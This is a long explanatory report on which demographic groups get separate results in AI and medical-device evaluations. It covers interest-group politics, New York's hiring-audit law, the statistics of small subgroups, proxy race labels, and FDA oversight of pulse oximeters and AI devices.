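"Small" in this argument refers to the number of people or firms that share the benefit, not to a minority of the population. Olson's theory therefore predicts that developers will organise well and most subgroups will not, whatever their size. He thought large groups could get round the problem by offering members something that outsiders don't receive. AARP, the American organisation for older people, attracts members with discounts and insurance, and can then lobby on their behalf.

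Many groups in the present dispute have another solution to this problem, which Olson largely left out: they rely on grants and donations from people who may not belong to the subgroup. The political scientist Jack Walker found in the 1980s that foundations, government agencies and wealthy individuals had helped to start many American interest groups. Common Sense Media, for example, doesn't need subscriptions from 13-year-olds to advocate for them. Whether a group forms therefore depends less on how many people a problem affects and more on whether the problem appeals to somebody with money.

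American medical research has a longer record of groups demanding to be counted, which the sociologist Steven Epstein describes in *Inclusion* (2007). For years, researchers often treated middle-aged white men as the standard patient. A 1977 Food and Drug Administration guideline kept most women who could become pregnant out of early drug trials, and a study of aspirin and heart attacks enrolled 22,071 doctors, all men. In 1986 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research, began to encourage applicants to include women. In 1990, congressional investigators reported that the NIH had done little to carry out this policy.

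The members of Congress who had asked for that investigation used it to push for a law. Women in the House, women's health groups and sympathetic doctors backed the effort, and advocates for minority health got racial and ethnic minorities included. The NIH Revitalization Act of 1993 required NIH-funded clinical research to include women and minorities. It also required researchers to design large trials so that they could check whether a treatment worked differently for either group, and it barred them from citing cost as a reason to leave these groups out.

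Women are half the population, so they are far from being the small group Olson described. Epstein attributes their success to a fairly small number of well-placed people who took up the cause, and to their use of existing categories. The census, medical records and civil rights law already included sex and race, so officials could write them into a rule without defining them first. Epstein calls this *categorical alignment*. Lesbian and gay health advocates later made similar arguments but found it harder, partly because few official forms recorded sexual orientation. Social class, which strongly affects health, never got comparable treatment.

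Epstein also had doubts about the victory, because researchers who routinely compare results by race may come to treat differences caused by poverty or discrimination as biological. Similarly, a table that shows lower AI accuracy for one ethnic group may lead readers to blame the group's way of speaking when the fault lies in the training data.

### A list fixed by law

In New York City's Local Law 144, legislators chose which groups must be reported. Since July 2023, employers in the city that use automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotions have had to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. For each group, the auditor divides the share of candidates the tool selects by the highest share for any group. If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, women have an impact ratio of 0.8.

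The law requires these ratios for sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of the two, such as Black women. Its categories come from a form on which larger American employers already report the make-up of their workforce to the federal government. This is a very clear example of Epstein's categorical alignment. Employers knew the categories, had software for recording them and had little reason to complain that they were vague.

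The form has no questions about age, disability, religion or sexual orientation, so the audits leave them out, although all four are protected in New York. A tool that rejects every applicant who uses a screen reader can pass its audit with perfect ratios. Omitting age is also odd in practice, since employers usually have their staff's dates of birth and can often estimate applicants' ages from their work history.

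Few employers have published anything. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, reports that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that tell candidates about the tool. The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that replace human judgement or weigh heavily in a decision, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool qualifies. An outsider cannot tell an employer that has no such tool from one that has decided the law doesn't apply.

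The city's own checks haven't helped much. New York's state comptroller reported in December 2025 that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors reviewing the same companies found at least 17 possible cases. Listed groups have therefore gained less than the law was meant to provide, and unlisted groups have gained nothing. Medical AI has similar problems with demographic reporting.

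### Need or organisation

Whether a group appears in reports seems to depend more on whether anyone has worked on this particular issue, and whether the category was already on the form, than on how powerful the group's lobby is. AARP has tens of millions of members and one of the best-known lobbies in Washington, yet New York's law omits age, and so does the list of traits that the National Fair Housing Alliance and its allies sent to NIST.

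Need and organisation are also hard to separate, because people who suffer discrimination have good reason to organise. Comparing groups that have mainly one or the other can help. Some subgroups, such as speakers of small languages or adults who read poorly, probably face large gaps and have almost nobody to speak for them on AI. Others are well organised but may face only small gaps. If developers mostly report on the first kind, need affects their choice of groups more than organisation does.

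Reuel and colleagues have published their study's data, but they scored reports by subject, not by group. A researcher would have to go back through the 186 release reports, record every group that each one names, and compare that list with the size of the gap for each group and the money and staff its organisations devote to AI. Timing would also help explain why a group appears. A first appearance soon after researchers publish a large gap suggests need, whereas one that follows a campaign or a change of government, with no new evidence of harm, suggests organisation or political pressure. Developers that don't sell to the US government offer a further check, since they have less reason to add a test of political viewpoint.

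Need is hard to measure fairly. Outside researchers have mostly tested popular American and Chinese models, and they too tend to study groups for which data and funding exist. A group that nobody has tested will appear to have no gap. A fair comparison would have to start with the same basic test for a broad range of groups, chosen regardless of who had asked for testing.

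## When results for a small group can be trusted

Reporting results for a group is of little use if the developer tested only a handful of its members. Suppose a system gets 24 of 25 cases right for one group and 22 of 25 right for another. The gap between 96% and 88% comes from only two cases and could easily be chance, even though it looks serious. A test this small can also easily miss a large, real gap.

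### How many cases are enough

A test score is an estimate, because a different sample of people would have given a slightly different result. A *confidence interval* is the range of true scores that the result is compatible with. Statisticians usually calculate 95% intervals, using a method that captures the true score in about 95 of every 100 tests. If the true score is *p* and the test has *n* cases, the margin on each side is roughly

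1.96 × √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*]

For a true score of 90%, this gives the following margins:

| Cases | Margin on each side |
|---|---|
| 25 | 12 points |
| 50 | 8 points |
| 139 | 5 points |
| 400 | 3 points |
| 3,457 | 1 point |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many cases. A gap between two groups is less certain than either group's score, because both scores contain error. If a system is 90% accurate for both groups and is tested on 139 cases from each, the margin of error on the gap is about 7 points, and about one test in six will show a gap of five points or more.

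The formula is unreliable for very small groups and near-perfect scores. If a system gets 10 out of 10 right, the formula gives a margin of zero, even though ten cases can't prove the system is perfect. *meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025) presents a software toolkit for medical AI that instead uses the *Wilson interval*, which gives a range of 72% to 100% for the same result.

A large test may also contain few cases that count towards the result. Walston and colleagues show this with software that looks for tuberculosis on chest X-rays. Its *sensitivity* is the share of people with the disease whom it flags, so healthy patients don't count towards it. To measure a sensitivity of about 90% to within 5 points, a study needs 139 people of each sex who have tuberculosis. If 10% of patients have the disease, that means about 1,400 patients of each sex, or 2,800 in total. One study with that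 prevalence had only 1,232 patients. Another had 3,047, but so few of them had tuberculosis (0.2%) that it would have needed about 85,000 of each sex. Walston and colleagues estimate that 14 of 21 tuberculosis datasets may be too small for this comparison. The same datasets may still be good for measuring false alarms, since most of the patients are healthy.

Cases also carry less information when several come from one person. The Stanford study of speech recognition used 4,282 matched audio clips from only 105 speakers, so a speaker who mumbles will produce many bad results. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, analysed these data in two ways. Race and sex seemed to have a combined effect beyond their separate effects when they counted every clip separately, but the evidence for this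 disappeared when they counted each speaker once. The differences by race and by sex remained.

### Subgroups within subgroups

Each extra trait divides the sample again. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 subgroups, so a test with 2,000 cases has an average of 50 in each. Real subgroups vary widely in size. In Herlihy and colleagues' sample of 5,000 diabetes patients, 2,689 were women, 620 of them were over 80, and only six of those were Hispanic. Nearly half of the study's 32 subgroups had fewer than 25 patients.

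Evaluators often leave small groups out or merge them into "other", which can combine people who have little in common. A good overall result doesn't show that a system works well for these groups. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) considers a system that fails 15% of the time for 1% of the population and 2% of the time for everyone else, when the maximum allowed failure rate is 5%. A 400-case test would pass this system about 85% of the time, but it would include only about four members of the subgroup, so the pass is no evidence about how often the system fails for them.

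Small samples can hide even large gaps. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time for most people but only 75% of the time for one subgroup. If a test includes five members of that subgroup, the system will get all five right in nearly one test in four. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) uses the term *resolution limit* for the point at which the statistical uncertainty is larger than the gap being measured. If a developer tests only five members of a subgroup and finds "no significant difference," that result is therefore almost no evidence that the system works equally well for them.

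### False alarms and star signs

Testing more groups makes it more likely that at least one will show a gap by chance. Suppose a system works equally well for everyone and an evaluator checks 20 groups for a gap. At the usual 5% significance level, each check has a 5% chance of finding a gap that isn't there. If the checks are independent, the chance that none of them finds a gap is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. The chance of at least one false gap is therefore 64%, and with 40 groups it is 87%.

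Medical researchers once used astrology to make this point. ISIS-2 was a trial of about 17,000 people with suspected heart attacks, half of whom took aspirin daily for a month. SHEU's *astrology aspirin and your heart* recounts that Richard Peto, one of the researchers, objected in principle when asked to go back through the data for additional results. His team eventually agreed, but first published an analysis by star sign.

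Peto (2011), in *Current misconception 3*, gives the number of deaths from heart and circulatory causes within a month:

| Star sign | Deaths with aspirin | Deaths without aspirin |
|---|---|---|
| Libra or Gemini | 150 | 147 |
| All other signs | 654 | 869 |
| Everyone | 804 of 8,587 | 1,016 of 8,600 |

Overall, aspirin reduced deaths by 23%, more than chance could plausibly explain. Yet it seemed useless for people born under Libra or Gemini and seemed to halve deaths among Capricorns. The researchers produced this pattern by looking through all 12 signs and grouping the least promising ones. Checking an AI system on every available group and publishing only the worst result is much the same.

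A mistaken conclusion about a subgroup once affected women's medical treatment. A 1978 trial tested aspirin in people who had recently had a transient ischaemic attack, a brief loss of blood flow to the brain. Aspirin appeared not to help women, though they made up only 179 of the 585 patients. According to *A Critical Examination of Subgroup Analyses*, the US Food and Drug Administration approved aspirin to prevent strokes after such attacks only in men, and did not include women until 1998.

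The comparison with AI is limited because nobody had reason to think that star signs affect how aspirin works, whereas software trained mostly on white speakers may well misunderstand other speakers more often. A gap that testers had good reason to expect is more credible than one found by searching through 40 subgroups.

### Planning the test

For this reason, evaluators should choose which groups to examine before they see the results. Peto would take a single planned comparison more seriously if the researchers also predicted its direction, but warns that a long list of planned comparisons can still mislead. Interest groups are well placed to make these predictions because they often know from members' complaints where a system is likely to fail.

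Barocas and colleagues distinguish *confirmatory* evaluations, which test a clear hypothesis and try to rule out other explanations, from *exploratory* ones, which look for possible problems. They consider most of the well-known evaluations that break results down by group exploratory. An exploratory result is a weak basis for a final verdict but a good reason to run a second test on new data.

Evaluators should also test the difference between groups directly. *An approach to addressing subpopulation considerations in systematic reviews*, a guide for people who assess medical evidence, makes this its main question about any subgroup finding. A clear result in one group and an unclear one in another don't show that the groups differ, because the second group may just be smaller.

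When an evaluator must test many groups, a correction can limit false alarms. The Holm–Bonferroni method, which Sutariya and Petersen use, starts with the strongest result. With 20 groups, that result must pass at 5% divided by 20, or 0.25%. The next must pass at 5% divided by 19, and so on until one fails. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less. But the stricter standard makes real gaps harder to detect. At 0.25%, a test needs nearly twice as many cases to find the same gap as reliably.

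Making fewer comparisons helps too. Comparing every pair among 40 subgroups takes 780 tests. Sutariya and Petersen instead compare each subgroup once, with people who differ from it on every trait, which takes 40 tests.

The most direct remedy is *oversampling*, which means collecting extra cases from small groups. *Conformance as a Distribution* calculates that properly testing the example subgroup, which makes up 1% of the population, would take an ordinary random sample of 31,200 cases. Only about 312 of those cases would come from the subgroup, so an evaluator who can recruit its members directly could skip most of the rest. To test chest X-ray software, Sutariya and Petersen picked 35 positive cases of each of 11 findings from each of five racial groups, or all the available cases if there were fewer than 35.

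A test that oversamples a small group no longer matches the population, so the evaluator must weight each group by its true share to calculate an overall score. Recruiting members of the group also takes money and their trust, and a constituency can help with this.

### Borrowing information from other groups

If more cases are impossible to get, an evaluator can make better use of the existing ones. Peto's advice for drug trials was to treat the overall result as a guide to each subgroup and give little weight to the subgroup's own figures. Statistical methods can do this by degrees, relying more on a group's own score when it has more cases. A simple version, *empirical Bayes*, estimates a group's score as

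overall score + *w* × (group's score − overall score)

Here *w* is the variance of true scores between groups, divided by the sum of that variance and the chance variance in this group's score. Suppose the overall score is 90% and true group scores have a standard deviation of 5 points. A group with 7 out of 10 cases right would get an estimate of about 86%, because ten cases are weak evidence, while a group with 700 out of 1,000 right would get an estimate of about 71%.

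The *structured regression* method of Herlihy and colleagues also borrows from groups that share a trait. It can estimate a score for Hispanic women over 80 partly from other women, other Hispanic patients and other people over 80. The method has five steps:

1. Calculate the ordinary score for every subgroup.
2. Estimate how much chance affects each score. The method assumes a variance of σ²/*n* and estimates σ² from all the subgroups together, so that a group of six patients doesn't have to supply its own estimate.
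3. Describe each subgroup by its separate traits, by relevant averages such as the number of earlier hospital visits, and by a marker for its exact combination of traits. The marker allows a subgroup to differ from what its separate traits would predict.
4. Fit a regression that predicts the scores from these descriptions. It minimises Σ(predicted score − ordinary score)²/variance + λ × Σ|coefficient|. Scores from large groups count for more, and the penalty, λ, removes effects that the data don't support.
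5. Choose λ by repeatedly fitting the model to nine tenths of the data and checking it on the rest. If λ is zero, every subgroup keeps its ordinary score. If λ is very large, they all get the same score.

A further procedure based on resampling then produces the confidence intervals.

To test the method, the researchers treated 73,988 hospital admissions as the whole population and repeatedly drew samples of 5,000. Structured regression came much closer to the true figures than ordinary scores did, especially for subgroups with 25 or fewer patients. Its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true value about as often as they should.

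Narrowing an interval by 20% is equivalent to adding about 56% more cases. That gain is useful, but six patients would still be too small a sample. The researchers detected no difference between groups in the share of high-risk patients the model missed. They concluded that the sample was too small to settle the question, not that the model worked equally well for everyone.

*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up that shares two authors with the earlier work, outperformed structured regression on several datasets. The method can also combine results from several customers of the same model, who need to share only an estimate of the variance and each group's average and number of cases. Combining results in this way roughly halved the typical error in a test on census data from 50 US states and territories. Small employers that use the same hiring software could benefit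 in the same way.

Both methods pull the groups' scores closer together, so they can understate a real gap. Khodak and colleagues warn that this could make a system look fairer than it is. A developer that publishes adjusted estimates should therefore publish the raw scores beside them.

### When a real gap misleads

Even a gap that chance cannot explain may not mean that a system treats a group worse. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that the best possible model will often score differently for different groups. One reason is that some groups have more difficult cases, as in this invented example:

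| Group | Share of cases that are easy | Score on easy cases | Score on hard cases | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 99% | 70% | 96% |
| B | 60% | 99% | 70% | 87% |
| C | 90% | 92% | 46% | 87% |

The system handles each type of case equally well for groups A and B, but its overall score is nine points lower for B because B has more hard cases. Its overall score is the same for B and C, even though it does worse for C on both easy and hard cases.

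Differences in how common a condition is can have a similar effect. Suppose a screening program flags 90% of people with a disease and clears 90% of people without it, in every group. In a group where 10% have the disease, half of the people it flags have the disease. In a group where 2% have it, the figure is about 16%.

Whether results differ between groups can also depend on the measure. Sutariya and Petersen found that chest X-ray software differed between racial groups in *specificity*, how often a test avoids false positives, but not significantly in how well it ranked patients by risk. Using the same cutoff for everyone produced a different balance of errors in each group. Those errors still affected patients, but a developer might fix them by changing the cutoff instead of retraining the model.

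Pfohl and colleagues suggest weighting the whole population's results to match the group's mix of cases before comparing them, as a way to separate case mix from treatment. In the example, if group A stands for the population, weighting its results to 60% easy cases lowers its score from 96% to 87%, which closes the gap with B. Group C already has the same mix as A, so its gap remains. In a test on American census data, differences in people's other recorded characteristics explained more of the racial gaps in predicting income than of those in predicting who had public health insurance.

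This comparison can also make a bad model look acceptable. Group B's cases may be hard only because the developer trained the system on too few similar people, and the weighting cannot separate those cases from ones that would be hard for any system. The comparison also depends on complete records. If many members of a group never see a doctor, software can predict the recorded diagnoses accurately and still be wrong about the group's health. An interest group may therefore accept that its members have harder cases and still demand a better product.

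### Wrong labels and artificial users

These calculations assume the evaluator knows who belongs to each group. If many members don't disclose their membership, a larger sample will narrow the confidence interval without making the score more representative.

Evaluators sometimes guess the missing labels. American lenders generally may not collect an applicant's race for loans other than mortgages, so regulators have used Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which estimates a person's race from their surname and address, using data on how common the surname is in each racial group and where members of each group live. The US government used such estimates in a series of car loan cases that began with Ally Bank in 2013.

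Wrong guesses about people's race mix the groups together. Suppose a lender approves 80% of white applicants and 60% of Black applicants. If 5% of the people labelled white are really Black, and 30% of those labelled Black are really white, the measured rates will be 79% for white applicants and 66% for Black applicants, a gap of 13 points instead of the true 20.

Errors in guessing race can also enlarge a measured gap. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) found this with car insurance premiums and voters' self-reported race in North Carolina. The errors varied with the racial make-up and wealth of each area, so part of a measured racial gap may reflect where people live. Earlier studies reviewed in the paper found errors in both directions, so an evaluator cannot assume that the true gap is larger than the measured one.

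Better methods can reduce the error. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and Goldin, 2023) describes one that cut it by up to 84% in estimates of racial differences in party registration from North Carolina's voter file. But the method assumes that surnames are unrelated to the outcome among people with the same race, address and other known characteristics. That assumption would be risky when testing a program that reads names on job applications.

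Simulated users avoid the need for personal data, but they may not behave like the people they represent. For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked real people to complete customer service tasks with a shopping assistant built on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The assistant succeeded in 50.6% of tasks for white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The researchers then had a language model play the customer. The assistant's success rates with simulated customers differed from those with real users by an average of 11.7 points for the white speakers and 20.3 for the Black speakers, so the simulation was least accurate for the people the assistant served worst.

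Changing the model that played the customer could also move the assistant's score by nearly nine points. But tests with real users can include too few people from a small group. The largest gap was among people aged 55 and over, but the researchers could recruit only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English in that age group.

### What a published result should state

A reader can judge a group's result only if the developer publishes more than the score. At a minimum, the developer should state:

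- how many people and how many relevant cases the test included for that group
- the raw score, the gap and a confidence interval for each, with any adjusted estimate shown separately
- how many groups the evaluator tested, which ones they chose in advance, and how they corrected for multiple comparisons
- how they determined group membership, and how many people had no label
- whether the users were real or simulated
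- what counted as a correct answer, and how the groups' cases differed
- the smallest gap that the test could reliably detect.

The last item keeps people from treating a small test as proof of equality. If one group's true score is 90% and each group has 139 cases, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 12 points, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. If a test finds no clear gap but could easily have missed a large one, the developer should call the result "unresolved".

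Confidence intervals also show which verdicts could easily change. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) reran fairness audits of the same models with different numerical settings, such as the precision of the computer's arithmetic. Six of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts whose interval included the pass mark changed, compared with none of the 43 whose interval excluded it.

A developer can report results even for a very small group, provided that publishing such small numbers doesn't identify anyone. If a system is right about five of six Hispanic women over 80, the developer can report 5 out of 6 with an interval of 44% to 97% and mark the result "unresolved". An advocacy group would then know that the next test needs more of these women.

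## Medical devices and whether reporting rules are followed

Reporting standards only help if developers follow them. Medical devices are a useful test of whether they do, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has recommended for more than a decade that device makers report results by group, but hasn't required it. The best-documented case is the pulse oximeter, a clip that estimates blood oxygen by shining light through a finger. It isn't an AI system, but AI devices go through the same FDA process.

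### How a device reaches the American market

Most devices with more than minimal risk need the FDA's permission before they go on sale. The usual route is *510(k) clearance*, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. This often requires no new clinical study. New types of device with low or moderate risk go through the De Novo route, and the riskiest devices need *premarket approval*, which requires the most evidence. Of the 691 AI devices examined in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025), 668 had come through 510(k), 20 through De Novo and three through premarket approval.

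Comparing a new device with an older one, its predicate, gives companies little reason to report results by group. If nobody checked how well the older device worked for elderly women, a company can show that its new device matches it without checking that either. Some predicates are also quite different products from the new device. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues found in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025) that about a third of the predicates for AI devices cleared in 2024 did not use AI.

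After the FDA clears a device, it usually posts a short evidence summary, which the company normally writes. The full application stays confidential, so the summary is often the only official account of the testing that a patients' group can read.

Congress took an interest in these gaps in 2012, when it passed the Food and Drug Administration Safety and Innovation Act. Section 907 told the FDA to report on how far applications for drugs and devices included data by sex, age, race and ethnicity, and then to publish a plan for improvement. The FDA issued the report in 2013 and the plan in 2014. Section 907 did not require manufacturers to test or publish anything. Among device applications, it covered only those for premarket approval, the route that three of the 691 AI devices took. The women's health movement had won a law on medical research in 1993, but that law applied only to studies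 funded by the National Institutes of Health.

The FDA followed up with guidance for device makers on sex in 2014 and on age, race and ethnicity in 2017. It recommended that companies enrol a suitable mix of people, look for differences between groups and report what they found. Companies may ignore such guidance if they can satisfy the law in another way, but they then risk more questions from reviewers and a later launch.

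### What pulse oximeters missed

In December 2020, Michael Sjoding and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a comparison of oximeter readings with blood tests from the same hospital patients. When the oximeter showed 92% to 96%, a range that seldom causes alarm, the blood test showed a dangerously low oxygen level, under 88%, in 11.7% of cases for Black patients and 3.6% for white patients. *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for doctors, uses these figures to explain how a hospital could send home a Black patient who needs oxygen. Sjoding and colleagues found a similar difference in a second set of patients from many hospitals, with 17.0% for Black patients and 6.2% for white patients.

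The likely cause is that the device compares how much red and infrared light the blood absorbs, and skin pigment affects the light too. A laboratory study had reported the problem in 2005, and in March 2013 the FDA recommended that manufacturers include people with dark skin in their tests.

According to *Reducing global inequities in medical oxygen access*, the report of a Lancet Global Health commission, that recommendation was to test about ten participants, at least 15% of them with dark skin, and it did not define "dark". A company could therefore follow it by testing two people whom it considered dark-skinned, which is far too few to detect a gap.

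Many companies did not report doing even that. A study in JAMA searched the public clearance summaries of pulse oximeters for terms relevant to this recommendation and found them in 4.1% of summaries from before the guidance and 25% of those since 2016. The increase suggests that the guidance had some effect, although attention to race in medicine was also growing. Some companies may have tested people with dark skin and left this out of the summary, and a summary that mentions skin tone may give no results for it.

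### Who pressed for better tests

Senators Elizabeth Warren, Cory Booker and Ron Wyden were among the first to press the FDA after the 2020 finding, writing to the agency in January 2021. On 19 February, the FDA warned patients and doctors that skin pigmentation, poor circulation and other factors could make readings inaccurate, but the warning did not change what manufacturers had to test.

In 2022 the FDA began studies of oximeters with two Californian universities, one on adults and one on children, and consulted a panel of outside advisers. The panel concluded that the devices' unequal performance put patients with dark skin at greater risk. It called for more accurate oximeters and a standard way to assess skin tone, which was broadly what patients' groups wanted. The public can speak at the panel's meetings, so these groups could make their case without a lobbyist.

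In November 2023, about two dozen state attorneys general complained that the FDA had done too little since that meeting. Later that month, the agency published a discussion paper on better tests, though it may have planned to do so anyway. Roots Community Health, a clinic in Oakland, California, with many Black patients, sued manufacturers and retailers in 2023 to stop them selling oximeters in the state without a warning about darker skin. It is unclear how much the lawsuit has changed the devices or their labels. Even a complete victory would bind only the companies in the case and would not set a national standard for testing.

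In January 2025 the FDA finally issued a draft of new guidance. By then the campaigners had obtained a safety warning, new research, two advisory meetings and much better recommendations, but no requirement.

### The 2025 draft

FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) would replace the 2013 guidance and ask for far more evidence:

| | 2013 guidance | 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | About 10 | At least 150 |
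| Participants with dark skin | At least 15%, or about 2 people | At least 25%, or about 38 people |
| Meaning of "dark" | Undefined | 8 to 10 on the Monk Skin Tone scale |
| Largest average gap between skin tones | No limit | Under 3.5 points at low oxygen levels and under 1.5 points at higher ones |

An assessor compares the participant's forehead with the ten shades of the Monk scale. Because people can disagree about shades, under the draft, companies should also measure skin colour with an instrument, both on the forehead and where the sensor touches the skin. At least half of the participants in the darkest group should have very dark skin by this measurement, so that a company can't fill the group with people at the lighter end of its range.

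The limits on the gap matter because the main measure of an oximeter's accuracy is an average over everyone. This measure, called *Arms*, is the square root of the average squared difference between the device's reading and the blood test. The draft asks for an Arms below 3 points. Suppose the typical error is 2 points for eight participants with light skin and 4 points for two with dark skin. The overall figure is

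√(0.8 × 2² + 0.2 × 4²) ≈ 2.5

The device would meet the limit even though its errors were twice as large for people with dark skin. Under the draft, a company would also have to show that the average error differed little between skin tones, with a confidence interval that stayed inside the limit.

British researchers have argued that the limit is still too generous. In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) tested five fingertip devices that the National Health Service (NHS) had given to Covid patients to use at home. They compared 11,018 readings with blood tests from 903 patients in intensive care. On average, the devices read 0.6 to 1.5 points higher for patients with darker skin than for those with lighter skin.

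These gaps matter because the NHS scheme told patients to seek medical help when their reading fell to 94% or below. If two people have a true level of 92% and the device shows 94% for one and 95% for the other, only the first is told to seek help. When the true level was 92% or lower, the devices showed more than 94% between 2.3 and 7.1 times as often for patients with darker skin as for patients with lighter skin. The worst device missed 62% of these cases in patients with darker skin and 27% in patients with lighter skin. False alarms, however, were more common for patients with lighter skin.

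Martin and colleagues therefore criticise the draft for allowing an average gap of up to 1.5 points. Their results support this criticism, since even the devices with the smallest gaps missed low oxygen at least twice as often in patients with darker skin. A limit on missed cases would more closely match what patients care about, but it would be harder to test. A company would need many readings close to the cutoff, and a laboratory can't safely keep volunteers at low oxygen levels for long.

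Another weakness is that the draft calls for healthy adult volunteers. The FDA's advisers thought that poor circulation, which is common in very ill patients, explained part of the gap, so a device could pass in the laboratory and do worse in intensive care. The Lancet commission complains more broadly that the statistics in oximeter standards are hard to understand. For example, a nurse who reads that a device has an Arms of 2.5 can't tell how often it will miss low oxygen in a Black patient.

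The British study also shows how an interest group can help improve a test. The researchers worked with Liberating Knowledge, a group whose members share experiences of belonging to racialised minorities, and held workshops on how to recruit Black and South Asian patients. About 31% of the patients whose ethnicity they knew were Asian and 24% were Black, so they had enough data to compare results across skin tones for every device.

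### Progress without a final rule

The guidance was still a draft in the autumn of 2026, almost six years after the Michigan study. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed pulse oximeters only under the heading "under construction", below both of the agency's priority tiers. They moved up to the second tier for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) explains that the agency publishes documents from this tier if it has the resources.

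The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) acted first, publishing a new edition of its oximeter standard in April 2026. Companies worldwide use the standard to design and test their devices. ISO's *Medical electrical equipment* (2026) lists more participants, a wider range of skin tones and more disclosure among the main changes, and companies that follow it must now measure how much their devices' performance differs between skin tones. According to *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements*, a 2025 draft of the standard set a much lower minimum than the FDA's, requiring at least six people from the three darkest shades among 24 participants.

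ISO standards are voluntary too, but manufacturers seem to be responding. In June 2026 Medtronic announced clearance for an oximeter it had tested on people with the full range of skin tones, and it mentioned the new ISO standard and regulators' rising expectations. *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor* (Pennic, 2026) reports that a month later Philips won clearance for a sensor it promotes as accurate across skin tones, with an Arms of 1.6 points. These are the companies' own announcements, and a single Arms figure doesn't show the gap between groups. Still, they suggest that a company may improve its tests before it has to if it expects a stricter rule and sees a chance to advertise.

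New devices do little for patients if their hospitals keep using the old ones. Oximeter readings also affect how doctors assess sleep apnoea, because sleep clinics often use them to count how many times a patient's breathing falters at night. In November 2026, researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, found that scoring by oxygen level picked up about 20% fewer of these events in Black participants than in white ones, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026). Doctors may therefore underestimate how severe a Black patient's sleep apnoea is.

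### What makers of AI devices publish

Several teams have counted how often the evidence for medical AI mentions demographic groups. Their figures vary widely, mainly because they read different documents and counted different things. Some counted descriptions of the people in a test, such as the share of women, which a company can easily provide without breaking down the results. Others counted separate results for each group, as disaggregated evaluation requires.

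Three teams read the FDA's public documents. Lin and colleagues covered devices cleared up to July 2023, and Almarie and colleagues covered those authorised in 2024. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, looked at 903 devices listed by August 2024. Only 505 of these had a reported clinical study, so the researchers calculated their percentages from that group.

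In *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software*, Kikuchi, Walston and colleagues (2026) read the package inserts that approved products must carry in Japan. Walston and colleagues instead examined journal articles that tested commercial radiology software. Such articles may contain more detail than a regulator's summary.

| Study | Documents | Described the people tested | Gave results by group |
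|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | FDA summaries, 691 devices | 4.5% | 8.7% |
| Almarie and colleagues | FDA summaries, 168 devices | 43.5% by sex, 15.5% by race or ethnicity | Not counted |
| Windecker and colleagues | FDA documents, 505 devices with a clinical study | 28.7% had information by sex, 23.2% by age | Not counted separately |
| Kikuchi and colleagues | Japanese package inserts, 20 products | None gave age, sex and ethnicity or nationality together | None by age, sex or ethnicity |
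| Walston and colleagues | 545 journal articles | 72% | 15%, or 14% with group sizes |

In the largest count of FDA summaries, 95.5% gave no demographic details and 91.3% gave no results by group. Sixty summaries gave results by group, but only 31 described the people tested. At least 29 therefore gave results for groups such as women and men without describing the mix of people in the test, which makes the results hard to judge. The samples were also often small. Among devices that reported a sample size, the median was 300, so a group making up 14% of the participants in a test that size would have had 42 people.

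Race appeared much less often than sex or age. Of the 60 summaries with results by group, 49 gave them by sex, 37 by age and 17 by race or ethnicity. Only one gave them by skin tone, even though the oximeter's problem with skin tone was well known. Similarly, of the 545 journal articles, 67 gave results by age, 62 by sex and nine by race or ethnicity.

Sixteen of the 20 Japanese inserts gave only the number of cases in the main performance test and didn't describe the patients. Other results in the inserts suggest that technical difficulty is a poor explanation for this. Three of the 20 products came with separate results for different brands of scanner, and several gave results by the experience or specialty of the doctors who used the software. These companies knew how to break down results, and did so for differences that hospitals ask about when they buy software.

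### What the counts can't show

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a public summary may leave out analyses that the FDA saw, although they expect summaries to include most of the data on safety and effectiveness. The low figures are therefore good evidence that the public lacks results by group, and weaker evidence that companies never ran the tests. Only someone with access to the full applications could tell how often companies skipped the tests and how often the summaries left out the results.

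What an interest group should ask for depends partly on whether companies already have results for its members. The FDA could require companies to include existing results in the summary at almost no cost, but a rule requiring new results would be much more expensive because companies would have to recruit more people. Of the 545 radiology articles, 392 described the patients by age, sex or race, but only 77 gave both the size of each group and its results. In many of the other studies, the researchers probably had the labels they needed to break down the results but never published the breakdown.

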